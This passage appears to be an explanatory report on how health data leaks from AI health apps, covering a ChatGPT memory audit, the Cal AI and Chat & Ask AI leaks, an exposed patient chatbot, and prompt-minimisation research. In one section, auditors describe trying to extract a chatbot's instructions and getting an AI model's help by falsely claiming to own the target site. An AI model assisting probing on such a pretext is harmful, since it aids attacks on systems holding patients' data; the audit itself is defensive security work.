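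More automation makes confirmation harder. Since August, some paid users have been able to set tasks that start when a new email arrives, so a stranger can start one by writing to them, though actions that need approval still wait for the user. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the release notes of 19 November, dots gained access to connected health data for reminders and suggestions. Dots can also text their owner through Linq, an outside messaging company. A text reminding Anna to take her sertraline could therefore give Linq the name of the drug, even though she never typed it.

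### What ChatGPT's memory kept

OpenAI doesn't create memories directly from connected records, but it can create them from conversations that use the records. If Anna discusses a laboratory result with ChatGPT, ChatGPT can remember it and use it in later chats on any subject.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), two researchers at Rutgers University, measured how much health data ends up in ChatGPT's memory. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, they analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A research team recruited the donors through the paid-task website Clickworker, and the donors exported their full ChatGPT histories up to February 2026. Software removed names, places and phone numbers before the analysis.

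The researchers then ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, offline to read each person's messages. It gave each conversation one of seven health labels, such as symptoms, lifestyle habits or stigmatised conditions, and a privacy risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the conversation contains no personal health data, and a 5 means it contains a patient number or a condition that could lead someone to lose their job or friends, such as HIV, addiction or a mental illness.

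The exports also included the entries ChatGPT had saved to memory and the user message before each one. The researchers ran the same model on these 7,051 entries, which came from 766 of the donors, or about nine each. To check whether users had asked for an entry to be saved, they searched the preceding message for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings.

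They found personal health data in 21.31% of conversations and 41.11% of memory entries, and that ChatGPT had saved 95.36% of the entries without being asked. From this they argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting medical traits and disproportionately keeps the most sensitive information. The table combines the percentages they report with others calculated from their published counts, which can be used to check each claim.

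| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| With a health label | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| With a risk score of 2 or more | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| With a risk score of 4 or 5 | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health-labelled items | 8.13% | 4.66% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of all items | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health-labelled items | 16.02% | 4.31% |

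### How far the audit's claims hold

The finding that ChatGPT saves nearly all its memories without being asked is solid. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, such as "from now on, assume I'm diabetic", but it found about 327 entries that people had asked for. It would have to have missed almost ten requests for every one it found to bring the automatic share down to half, which is unlikely. That share covers all memories, including coding preferences, and the researchers don't give a separate figure for health.

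They are less convincing when they call this a contradiction of OpenAI's documentation. One version of OpenAI's memory FAQ, which they reproduce from earlier work, stated that ChatGPT may save details without a request, but also that OpenAI trained it not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. The audit found 135 entries about stigmatised conditions and 68 with direct clinical identifiers. Some donors may have asked ChatGPT to save theirs, but there were so few requests overall that it probably saved many of these entries without being asked, contrary to the FAQ's second statement.

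The 41.11% figure is much weaker. Of the 2,899 memory entries with a health label, at least 1,608 have a risk score of 1, which the researchers define as containing no personal health data. The model's instructions list seven health labels and none for "not health", although the scoring rules mention that case. An entry like "User is a 34-year-old engineer" could easily have been given the label for age, sex and occupation, which accounts for 62.26% of the health-labelled entries. Counted by score, health data appears in 18.3% of memory entries, slightly less often than in conversations.

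High-risk entries make up practically the same share of memory as of conversations, which also doesn't support the idea that memory concentrates sensitive data. Stigmatised conditions make up a smaller share of health entries in memory than in chats, but this understates how common they are in memory because the count of health entries there is inflated. As a share of all content, they are about equally common in both. Symptoms are clearly rarer in memory. The researchers use anonymised examples to show how a passing cough becomes an ongoing condition in memory, but they don't count how often this happens.

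However, if the labels are right and the scores are wrong, memory entries fall into the high-risk categories (clinical identifiers, named clinics and stigmatised conditions) more often than conversations do (5.5% against 3.9%). The labels and scores contradict each other too often to tell which are more reliable.

The same percentage of health content can also carry more risk in memories than in chats. A chat about depression stays in the history until someone opens it, while a memory about depression can enter the prompt for any later chat, including one that involves a plugin. Anna has perhaps nine memories and sends 90 questions a month, so a single memory can be more exposed than a hundred old chats. Most memories with a health label concern age, sex or occupation, which could help identify someone if the memories leaked.

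The 21.31% for conversations is probably also too high. The researchers told the model to assume that anyone who mentions a symptom, drug or laboratory result is describing themselves unless they state otherwise, so a pharmacy student's homework would count. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied the same pool of donations before filtering and classed 15,555 of 202,590 conversations (7.7%) as about health. Depending on the country, 46% to 64% of those concerned the user's own health, or 3.5% to 5% of all conversations.

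The two studies counted different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted conversations by topic, so they would miss a chat about recipes in which someone mentions an allergy, and OpenAI's finding about the health space suggests that such chats are common. The true share of conversations with personal health data most likely lies between the two estimates. Even at the lower estimate, a person with a few hundred chats would have a dozen or so about their own body.

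There are smaller problems too. Two reviewers checked 200 of the model's labels and accepted 94%, but they drew the sample from the health categories, so the check can't show how much health data the model missed. Software had already removed names and places, so the audit can't measure how often people disclosed them. Zaman and Hoque say they excluded users with ten messages or fewer. Under that rule, the 195 excluded users would account for at most 1,950 conversations, but more than 23,000 are missing from the final set. The donors were mostly young men who could manage a data export, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

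The audit covers a system that OpenAI has since replaced as the default. ChatGPT used to save separate entries that users could read one by one. Zaman and Hoque write that in September 2026 OpenAI switched to a "Memory Summary" that hides individual entries by default, though users can go back to the old version. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, now draws on many conversations at once. Because it runs by itself, it makes little sense to ask whether the user requested a particular memory. As far as the researchers know, data exports no longer include memory entries, so outsiders can't repeat the audit on the new system.

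The donations also ended in February 2026, months before ChatGPT could use connected records in ordinary chats, and hospital connections have only worked in the US. The audit therefore can't show what happens to connected records, only that memory saves health information people type.

Zaman and Hoque propose that apps show each health memory as they save it, with an undo button, and let users block health memories while keeping others. In their trials, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a health block is a project with project-only memory, which keeps what ChatGPT learns inside that project. It works only if the user remembers to ask every health question there, a habit most users of the January version didn't keep.

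### Other assistants that connect records

The search engine Perplexity offers a similar connection. Pennic (2026) reported in March, in *Perplexity and b.well Connected Health Partner for AI-Powered Medical Records Search*, that Perplexity had also chosen b.well as its partner. b.well also competes with both, because its own app includes an assistant called bailey, which draws on a patient's clinical, insurance, pharmacy, wearable and behavioural data.

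Switching assistants therefore doesn't necessarily change the intermediary. If Anna tried ChatGPT, disliked its terms and moved to Perplexity, a second company would hold her questions, and b.well might fetch her records both times. She would also have to disconnect ChatGPT, since closing the app leaves the connection in place. An attacker who broke into b.well could affect patients who believe they use unrelated products.

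The audit compares ChatGPT's memory with that of other assistants only briefly. Zaman and Hoque describe Anthropic's Claude as relying mainly on material that users manage themselves, and Google's Gemini as drawing on other Google services, where a health question could be combined with information from someone's calendar or email. They tried to test this with exports from their own accounts but found no memory entries in either company's files. ChatGPT therefore looks worst in the audit partly because, until this autumn, it was the only assistant whose memories an outsider could count.

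## Leaks from the app's own storage

Even if an app's model provider stores no prompts, users' data can leak from the app's own database, which holds their health profiles and often their past prompts. Several leaks in 2026 came from this kind of storage, and none required an attack on a model provider.

### The Cal AI leak

Cal AI, which estimates the calories in a meal from a photo, has passed 15 million downloads. On 9 March 2026, someone using the name "vibecodelegend" posted what appeared to be its user data on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. teiss' *Alleged Cal AI data breach exposes data* describes eight compressed files totalling 14.59 GB, while Hackread's *MyFitnessPal-Owned Cal AI Hit by Data Breach Affecting 3M Users* (2026) reports that the poster gave the size as 12 GB.

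| Contents | Entries |
|---|---|
| App settings | Over 5 million |
| Weight records | About 3.5 million |
| Profiles with gender, goals and body measurements | About 3.2 million |
| Subscriptions, linking user numbers to email addresses and payments | About 3 million |
| Profiles with usernames, full names and in-app achievements | About 350,000 |
| Meal logs, group memberships, links between email addresses and user numbers | Fewer |

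The data also included dates of birth, and the meal logs showed what time people ate. Some accounts had birth dates in 2014, which would make their owners 11 or 12 years old. Hackread reports that the data also included social media profiles and login PINs.

None of these reports lists prompts, chats or meal photos among the leaked data. The leak therefore seems to have exposed the data that an app like Cal AI can put into prompts, but not the prompts themselves. *MyFitnessPal Acquires Rival AI Nutrition-Tracking App* (Rehfeldt, 2026) describes a feature that estimates body fat from front and side photos of the user, and no report mentions those photos either.

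The leak also seems to contain little history for most people, since it has 3.5 million weight records for 3.2 million profiles, an average of 1.1 each. Most people probably entered their weight once, when they set up the app, and many may have stopped using it long before the leak. If Cal AI had deleted the profiles of people who had left, their data would not have been in the leak.

### What Cal AI has confirmed

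The data is probably genuine. Hackread analysed it and found strong signs that it was. Researchers at the news site Cybernews agreed, according to SC Media's *Over 3M allegedly impacted by Cal AI app breach*, although they noted that the account behind the post looked new.

Hackread asked Cal AI for comment on the day of the post and had received no reply when it published. The company doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied the leak since, although US breach notification rules can apply to health apps. There seem to be no public regulatory decisions or lawsuits over the leak.

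Two other disputes are easy to confuse with the leak. Apple removed Cal AI from the App Store in April because of its payment system (MacRumors, 2026). Cal AI fixed the problem and returned to fourth place among health and fitness apps. MyFitnessPal, the diet app that owns Cal AI, also faces a privacy lawsuit, which predates the leak. That suit concerns visitors to the MyFitnessPal website who had rejected cookies, as Grande reported in January in *Fitness App Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Tracking Cookies* (2026).

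teiss wrote that Cal AI had bought MyFitnessPal. Hackread made the same mistake and later corrected it. MyFitnessPal bought Cal AI, as The Next Web's *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens* reported. The deal closed in December 2025, according to Ekpotu (2026), in *MyFitnessPal Buys Teens’ Calorie App After 15M Downloads in 2 Years*, and MyFitnessPal announced it on 2 March, a week before the leak. The new owner therefore had about three months to check how Cal AI stored its data. It also had reason to, since hackers had stolen the details of more than 150 million MyFitnessPal users in 2018, when the sports brand Under Armour owned the company.

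MyFitnessPal connected to ChatGPT Health in January 2026. OpenAI's promises about that connection cover only the copy of the data in ChatGPT, not MyFitnessPal's own databases.

### What a hidden email address protects

Nearly 1.2 million of the 2.8 million email addresses in the leak, about 43%, are Apple relay addresses. When people sign in to an app with an Apple account and choose to hide their email address, Apple gives the app a random address and forwards the mail.

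An Apple relay email address helps against two common uses of leaked data. A criminal can't look the address up in other leaks, because Apple creates a different one for each developer. Emailing the victim is also harder, because Apple's relay is designed to forward mail only from senders the developer has registered.

Contact details let a thief put pressure on individual victims. In 2020 attackers stole session notes about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy clinic, then wrote to the patients one by one and demanded money. The Cybernews researchers considered the contact details the most sensitive part of the Cal AI data because a scammer can combine them with the rest of a profile to write a convincing message.

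Hiding an email address behind a relay does very little to protect a user whose profile includes a full name or a social media account. But only about 350,000 entries include full names, so for many relay users the leak may contain little more than a date of birth, gender, height and weight.

By a rough calculation, those four details usually narrow the search to one profile. If the 3.2 million profiles are half women, with birth dates spread evenly over 40 years, about 110 women share any given date of birth. About one in 17 of them would match a given typical height to the nearest centimetre, which leaves about six, and those six will usually differ in weight.

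A stranger couldn't do much with this data, because there is no public list of people's birth dates and heights. But a former partner or colleague who knows a woman's birthday and can guess her height and weight has a good chance of finding her entry. They would then learn her target weight and, if she logged her meals, when she eats.

The masking itself may also have been faulty. *Apple Hide My Email Class Action* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a flaw that allegedly let people trace Apple's hidden addresses back to the real ones. The plaintiffs say that Apple learned of the flaw in June 2025 and kept selling the feature. The suit seems to concern iCloud+, Apple's paid service, so the flaw may not affect the relay addresses in the Cal AI data.

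### How a database ends up open

The person who posted the Cal AI data blamed an exposed database on Firebase, the Google service that Diet Helper also uses to store its users' diets. In many apps, the phone sends a request to the operator's server, which checks who is asking and then reads the database. With Firebase, the phone can read the database directly, and the operator writes access rules that determine who may see what. Every copy of the app contains the database's address, so it can't be kept secret, and the rules are the main protection.

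| Access rule | Who can read Anna's profile |
|---|---|
| Anyone may read | Anyone who finds the address |
| Any signed-in user may read | Anyone who creates an account |
| Users may read only their own data | Anna |

Developers often choose the first rule while building an app because everything works immediately, and then forget to change it. The second rule looks safe but barely differs from the first if anyone can open an account.

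Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, seems to have made the second mistake. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* explains that Firebase's default settings make it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user. A security researcher called Harry could read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. The files contained complete chat histories, with times and the model each person had chosen. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly. The messages would have been exposed even if all three providers had deleted their copies within a day.

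Codeway, the app's developer, fixed the problem in all its apps within hours of hearing about it, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). The fix doesn't help if someone else had already copied the data. Harry's scanning tool found the same kind of fault in 103 of 200 iPhone apps. Malwarebytes doesn't explain how Harry chose the 200, so this doesn't show that half of all apps have it, but the fault is clearly common. An earlier scan found more than 900 websites with open Firebase databases and about 125 million exposed records, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google Firebase websites might have leaked data online*.

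### A patient chatbot that kept its chats

A smaller service exposed patients' actual questions. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, audited a public chatbot for patients. They don't name the chatbot, its developer or the disease, to prevent misuse and protect patients' trust. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The collection contained eight documents, including patient leaflets and scientific articles.

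Anyone could read the latest 1,000 conversations without logging in. Each record contained the patient's question, the full answer, the time and a keyword for the topic. The conversations covered several months and several languages. As a visitor typed, the website also suggested questions, including some that earlier users had asked.

Madrid-García and Rujas report that the records contained no direct identifiers. But they chose not to analyse individual chats, and some patients may well have mentioned a name, a clinic or a town in the 1,000 free-text questions. People tend to ask a chatbot about things they would hesitate to raise with a doctor or their family. A relative who knew when a patient had used the service could have used that time to look for the question.

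The website also exposed the full text of its documents, the chatbot's instructions, its search settings and a description of 25 functions of its API. The key for its document database was blank.

The auditors tried eight ways of getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions, including asking for them in French and asking for a poem about its purpose, and it generally deflected these attempts. But the website's own software sent the instructions to the visitor's browser with every question. The stored conversations leaked from another part of the site, without any request reaching the model. A reviewer who tested only the chatbot's answers could therefore have judged the service safe.

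The service's published description promised that it did not store personal information or chat histories. Madrid-García and Rujas don't explain why the description didn't match what the service did. The developers might have written it first and switched on logging later, perhaps to find faults, without thinking of the log as a chat history. Patients had no way to check this. The description also called the chatbot's instructions patient-centred and validated by AI specialists, but the instructions in use were short and generic.

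The developers took the service offline after the auditors reported the problems in April 2026. This is a single, anonymous case, so outsiders can't verify it, but the auditors reproduced every finding by hand using only an ordinary browser's built-in tools.

They had first explored the site with Claude Opus 4.6, through a consumer subscription. They falsely told the model that they had built the chatbot, and it refused none of their requests. Someone with little technical skill can get the same help, so the operator of a small health app can't count on it being too obscure to attack.

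### Keys, access rules and logs

Madrid-García and Rujas set out minimum requirements for such services, and most of them are normal practice for any website that holds private data.

Secret keys and settings belong on the operator's server. Someone who extracts the model API key from an app can send prompts at the operator's expense. They may also be able to open files the operator has stored with the provider, which could include Anna's laboratory report. The server should send the phone only the answer and its references, because the phone doesn't need the instructions, the search scores or the raw passages.

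The access rules should let Anna read only her own data and require staff to log in before they can see anyone else's. A developer can test this in a few minutes by opening a second account and trying to read the first account's profile, then trying again without an account. Encrypting the database, which the auditors also recommend, protects against a stolen disk, but it doesn't help if the database decrypts records for anyone who requests them.

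A weak login can expose stored data even when the rules controlling access to it are good. According to the person who posted the Cal AI data, the app used a four-digit PIN and didn't limit the number of attempts. Software making ten guesses a second could try all 10,000 possible PINs in about 17 minutes. A limit of five attempts an hour would raise that to 2,000 hours. But an attacker who tried one PIN on each of three million accounts would still get into about 300 of them, so the operator also needs a stronger login than a PIN.

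Limits and alarms can also catch someone copying the whole database. Anna's phone reads one profile, so a request for thousands should trigger an alert.

Deleting conversations sooner reduces what a leak can expose. The patient chatbot's 1,000 conversations covered several months, an average of about 11 a day at most. If the developers had deleted each one after a week, a visitor would have found fewer than 80. Engineers can find many faults from a request's time, length and error message, without storing its text.

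This works for logs but not for the profile, which the app needs for as long as Anna uses it. If the operator kept the profile on her phone instead, a leak from its server would expose far less. But data on a phone can leak too. In February 2026, Oversecured's *Security Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Mental Health Apps* reported that several popular Android apps sent data between their own parts without specifying who should receive it. Another app on the same phone, such as a flashlight, could have intercepted conversations with an AI therapist. Oversecured sells security checks and withheld details of the flaws because they had not been fixed, so its findings are hard to assess.

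### Outside security reviews

The auditors recommend an independent security review before launch and regularly afterwards, including tests that use AI models the way an attacker would. A review before launch would probably have found the patient chatbot's open records, since the auditors needed little equipment to find them. Later reviews matter because a single rule change can expose a database that was previously secure.

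A review of the app alone would probably have missed the break-in at Yazio, a German app for tracking calories and fasting. Baros (2026) reported in *Yazio* on 5 December that the company had confirmed a mid-November intrusion. The intruder used stolen technical credentials to enter an internal data analysis system, and could see email addresses, names, weights, heights and subscriptions, but not passwords.

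Yazio's users at least learned within about three weeks what had happened, while Cal AI's have had to rely on journalists and the hacker. Good access rules on an app's main database don't protect a second copy that the company keeps for analysis. Analysts rarely need to know who a user is, so the company can leave names and email addresses out of that copy. It can also replace exact weights with ranges, since a chart of users' progress looks much the same either way.

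## How much of the profile the model needs

An app can make the personal details in its prompts vaguer, or leave some out, so that the model provider has less to store, leak or hand over. Whether this makes the answers worse depends on how much of the profile the model needed. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured this by removing personal details from prompts, then putting them back until the answers were as good as before.

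### Finding the smallest sufficient prompt

The experiment treats each personal detail in a prompt separately and allows three actions:

- keep the detail as it is
- generalise it, for example from "New York" to "a city in the US"
- remove it and leave only a label, such as GEOLOCATION

The software's changes to the details must not make the answer worse. For everyday requests, the software first replaces each label in the answer with the real detail, so a letter to NAME1 becomes a letter to the right person. GPT-4o then compares this answer with the answer to the full prompt, and passes it if it covers every key point the user raised. For multiple-choice questions, the model has to pick the right option five times in a row.

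The search has two stages. In the first, the software tests each detail alone, removing it and then generalising it while the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the answer fails both times, the software keeps that detail unchanged. The second stage starts from the least revealing prompt that the first stage allows. If its answer fails, the software writes new versions that each restore one detail by one step, from removed to generalised or from generalised to kept. It always tests the least revealing untested version next and stops at the first that passes.

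The software uses a small language model trained to judge which of two versions reveals less. The model's choices matched those of human judges on 71% of the test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four in five judges agreed with one another. Fewer than half of the pairs had that much agreement, so "least revealing" is a rough notion.

Anna's prompt contains twelve personal fields, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible versions. Suppose that the full prompt produces the answer "Half the bar is fine with your diabetes, ideally with some nuts." Removing only the words "type 2 diabetes" does no harm, because the metformin and the blood-sugar readings imply the same thing. No field is indispensable by itself, so the second stage can start from a prompt that says nothing about her. A shortened run might look like this:

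| Attempt | What the prompt reveals about Anna | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fine as an occasional snack | Fails, ignores her blood sugar |
| 2 | She is in her forties | Fine as an occasional snack | Fails |
| 3 | She takes a prescription medicine | Fine, but ask a pharmacist | Fails |
| 4 | She has a condition that affects blood sugar | Half the bar, with some nuts | Passes |

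The final prompt contains no name, age, date, medicine or mention of depression. But the search can't protect Anna while she uses the app, because the software first sends the provider's model the full prompt to learn how good the answer should be. An operator could instead run the search on invented profiles, find out which fields are needed to answer snack questions, and write those fields into fixed rules.

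### Results on everyday prompts

Zhou's team ran the search with nine models on 315 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Results from four of the models show the range.

| Model | Removed | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

Larger models generally needed less personal information than small ones, and the team leaves the reason for further research. The difference helps privacy because the large models run on other companies' servers. A model small enough to run on a phone needs more of the details, but they can stay on the phone.

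The team also had two other models try to guess the missing details from the remaining text. Depending on the dataset, the models recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of the removed details and 5.6% to 14.9% of the generalised ones.

The 85.7% figure mostly reflects names, places, employers and dates. In the larger of the two collections, only 49 of the 1,190 details concerned health, and GPT-5 did not need 43 of those. The sample includes only requests with at least three kinds of personal detail, so it contains more unneeded detail than ordinary chats. Health app prompts also include many details that the question doesn't require.

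### Results on medical questions

Health details are much more common in the 108 medical exam questions that the team tested, where they make up 743 of 976 personal details. The team used these questions to measure how many details the search could remove before the model got the answer wrong. They also recorded what each model chose when it saw the question and had to pick an action for every detail at once, without testing anything.

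| Model | Search: health details removed / generalised / kept | Model's own choice: removed / generalised / kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% / 2.7% / 1.9% | 51.8% / 43.5% / 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9% / 1.5% / 1.6% | 0% / 98.5% / 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8% / 3.5% / 1.7% | 0% / 15.2% / 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.3% / 6.9% / 4.8% | 0% / 99.9% / 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.1% / 14.3% / 61.6% | No usable output |

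For GPT-5, the search also removed all 113 ages and all 58 mentions of the patient's sex. When GPT-5 itself selected what to remove, it removed 57.5% of the ages and 74.1% of the mentions of sex.

The search results are too good to guide health apps. Only 34 of the 743 health details survived in any form for GPT-5, so at least 74 of the 108 questions lost all of theirs. GPT-5 still picked the right option five times in a row on each of those questions. No doctor could diagnose a patient without knowing their symptoms, age or sex, so GPT-5 must have found the answer in the options, the remaining wording, or its memory of a published exam question. Zhou and colleagues say future work should check for this last possibility, called test-set contamination.

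The way the team filtered the questions makes this more likely. It kept a question only if all nine models, including the smallest, answered the full version correctly five times. This ensures that later mistakes come from the missing details and not from the difficulty of the question. But it also excludes questions that a very weak model gets wrong, including difficult ones in which a single detail, such as an allergy, decides the answer. The search also favours lucky guesses. With four options, a model that always gives the same guess has a one-in-four chance of passing with no information, and each further version gives it another chance.

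### Why models overshare

When the models made their own choices, they generalised or kept most of the details that the search had removed. Most still generalised details rather than removing them, despite instructions that removal gives more protection. GPT-5 and LG's Exaone Deep, the two models that reason before answering, removed the most, but still far less than the search did.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify what information they need to solve a task. The search tests this by trying, while a model that chooses in one step has to predict how another answer would turn out. The instructions probably contribute too, since they allowed a stronger action only if the quality stayed the same, so an uncertain model will choose the weaker one.

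Some of this oversharing is sensible. Claude Sonnet 4 kept 84.8% of the health details in questions about a patient's illness, as most doctors would. This counts as oversharing only when compared with a search that may have benefited from memorised answers.

Language models are better at spotting details that clearly don't belong than at finding the minimum a model needs. The separate model that chose the fields in Bagdasarian and colleagues' assistant was good at spotting them, but it was tested on whether each field suited the task, not on whether it chose the minimum. For Anna's app, a model could probably leave out her penicillin allergy reliably, but it might well include all three blood-sugar readings when one would do.

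### What a health record adds

The best evidence for sending more data comes from a study in which Sayres and colleagues added health records to prompts. Clinicians rated a sample of the answers and found them much more helpful when the model had a short profile. Software rated the answers to every question on the same scale, from −1 to 1, and the scores were 0.17 without a record, 0.92 with the short profile and 0.95 with the full notes. The gain appeared in web searches, chatbot questions and questions that patients had asked their healthcare team by phone.

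The study's design probably makes the gain larger than it would be in an app. The team paired web searches only with records that made the question plausible, and filled in the chatbot questions with the patient's own conditions and medicines, so the study can't show what a record adds to an unrelated question. The answers with a record also came from a prompt that asked for clinical reasoning, while the others came from the question alone. The team reports that extra guidance helped only modestly, so this explains little of the difference.

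More data also brought more mistakes. The software raters found errors about time, such as treating a discontinued medicine as current, in 2.79% of answers with the short profile and 5.74% of answers with the full notes. When one user asked how to treat skin redness, the answer considered only conditions already in the profile, and a clinician flagged it as potentially harmful. The clinicians' ratings of overall harm didn't differ significantly between answers with and without a record.

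The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used different standards. Zhou's team checked whether an answer covered everything the user had raised, while the clinicians judged whether it helped a particular patient whose record they had read. A general answer about snoring meets the first standard, but it fails the second if the patient has sleep apnoea and the answer doesn't mention it.

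Even the clinicians found the answers just as helpful when the model received a short profile, with about 2% as many words, instead of the full notes. The study didn't test an even smaller selection, such as only the conditions relevant to the question. An operator can therefore leave out clinical notes, names and exact dates with some confidence, but would have to test for itself which conditions and medicines it can leave out.

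### Rewriting the question locally

Instead of choosing which profile fields to send, an app can have a small model on the user's device rewrite the request to leave out personal details. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a large remote model answers the rewritten request, and the local model then combines that answer with the original request.

Anna's phone might send, "What should someone with type 2 diabetes consider before eating a snack bar with 14 g of sugar?" The provider returns general advice, and the local model adjusts it to her latest reading. Her age, her depression and her medicines stay on the phone.

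The team tested the system on 237 real chatbot requests, with Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o mini as the remote model. A model acting as judge rated 85.5% of the answers at least as good as the originals, and 7.5% of the private details reached GPT-4o mini. Deleting the details without rewriting the request lowered that share of answers to 77.2%. But Llama alone scored 81.5% and sent nothing to GPT-4o mini, so the remote model added only four percentage points.

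Smaller local models did much worse. With Llama 3.2 1B, which fits on a phone more easily, quality fell to 58.0% and 39.3% of the details leaked. The requests were mainly job applications, business matters and emails. The team also notes that medical conditions are harder to detect than names.

PAPILLON looks for private details, whether or not the task needs them. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, trained a rewriter to keep only the details a task needs. For instance, it should keep a peanut allergy in a request for hiking snacks but remove it from a request for a computer script. Each detail in their test requests is labeled essential or unnecessary. In training, the rewriter gets the lowest possible score if any unnecessary detail remains. Otherwise, its score rises with the share of essential details it keeps and falls if the text gets too long.

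The team tested the rewriter on exam-style medical questions to which GPT-4o had added irrelevant personal details. GPT-4o was also the remote model. Where the table names Llama 3.1 8B, that model wrote the final answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Questions that still contained an unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question to GPT-4o | 79.5% | All |
| Presidio, Microsoft's tool for masking names and similar details | 64.2% | 1.8% |
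| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 46.7% |
| Trained rewriter with Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 60.7% | None sent |

The trained rewriter clearly beats PAPILLON, but still scores 13 points lower than the unprotected question. Some of that loss probably comes from Llama, which writes the final answer. The loss is much larger than the exam results of Zhou's team suggest. Huang's team didn't restrict the test to questions that every model could answer, which is another reason to distrust the 95.4%.

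Presidio does surprisingly well on the medical questions, probably because the details added to them were of kinds it recognises, but it left unnecessary details in 89.6% of the general requests. An irrelevant mention of depression would be harder for it to catch.

A broader check by another language model found some kind of leak in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's prompts, most often clues that are harmless separately but could identify someone when combined. In 6.6% of cases, the rewriter also invented a sensitive detail that wasn't in the question, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child who had turned pale. An invented symptom could change the advice. Like PAPILLON, the rewriter handles each question separately, so it doesn't protect against what a provider can learn from a month of questions.

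*PrivScope* (2026) applies local rewriting to an agent that searches for a doctor for the user. It also records where each detail in an outgoing message came from, which could help catch a fact left over from an earlier task.

### A model on the phone

If the whole language model runs on Anna's phone, the prompt doesn't have to leave the phone. No provider can log the prompt, train on it or hand it to a court, and the app operator doesn't need to see it either. The prompt could still be exposed to someone who unlocks the phone, to another app that exploits a flaw, or through a backup that includes the chat history. If the app looks up the snack bar online, the database operator still receives that query.

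The main drawback is lower-quality answers. In Huang and colleagues' medical test, Qwen2.5 1.5B by itself answered 34.0% of the questions correctly, Qwen2.5 7B by itself answered 47.3%, and GPT-4o answered 79.5%. The gap was much smaller on general requests, where a judge rated the 7B model's answers at least as good as GPT-4o's 89.9% of the time. Anna's snack question is closer to a general request than to a medical exam. These models date from 2024, and both small and large models have improved since.

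Memory is the other limit on running local models on a phone. PAPILLON ran its local models on a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, several times what a phone has.

### Cloud servers that prove what they run

A provider normally has to hold a prompt in readable form to answer it. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2025) explains that, with confidential computing, the processor decrypts data only within its own secure boundary, so the readable text never sits in the server's main memory. Through remote attestation, the user's device can also request cryptographic proof of what software the server is running before sending anything.

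Apple has built this kind of check into Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that nobody but the user can access the data. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone proves to Apple that it may use the service and receives a token. Apple signs the token without being able to recognise it later.
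2. The phone exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, which pay for individual requests.
3. It checks the server's software and encrypts the prompt for that server.
4. A relay run by another company forwards the request. The relay sees the phone's IP address but can't read the prompt, and Apple's server can read the prompt but doesn't see the address.
5. The server answers and deletes the prompt.

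This protects against Apple's own staff, the relay company and anyone who later breaks into Apple's storage. There would be no old prompts to preserve under a court order like the one against OpenAI. The protection doesn't remove names from the text, so a server running faulty software could still connect "Anna Keller" with her diabetes.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the iPhone and Mac side of the system. They confirmed that the devices follow Apple's published protocol and that answers didn't depend on earlier requests. They found that Apple's servers accepted the same "one-time" token two to five times and didn't check the signature on the longer-lasting token. Another value in the tokens could link requests from the same device, though only the server that processes a request receives all the parts needed to do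 this.

These flaws mostly concern who may use the service, not who can read a prompt. The bigger problems for users are that the device doesn't tell them when a request goes to the cloud and that no setting keeps all processing on the device. For example, proofreading ran on the Mac, but summarising a text used the cloud. Apple publishes the server software, but outsiders can't rebuild it from source code to confirm that the two match. Apple (2026) has also published an Ernst & Young report on its controls over the system that provisions the servers, covering the year to April 2026.

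In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's chips. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core rules remain, including that servers keep no data and that administrators have no special access to them while they are running. However, users now also depend on hardware from Google, NVIDIA and Intel working as promised.

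Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which it introduced in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. It also combines sealed hardware with attestation, and Google promises that even its own staff can't read the data.

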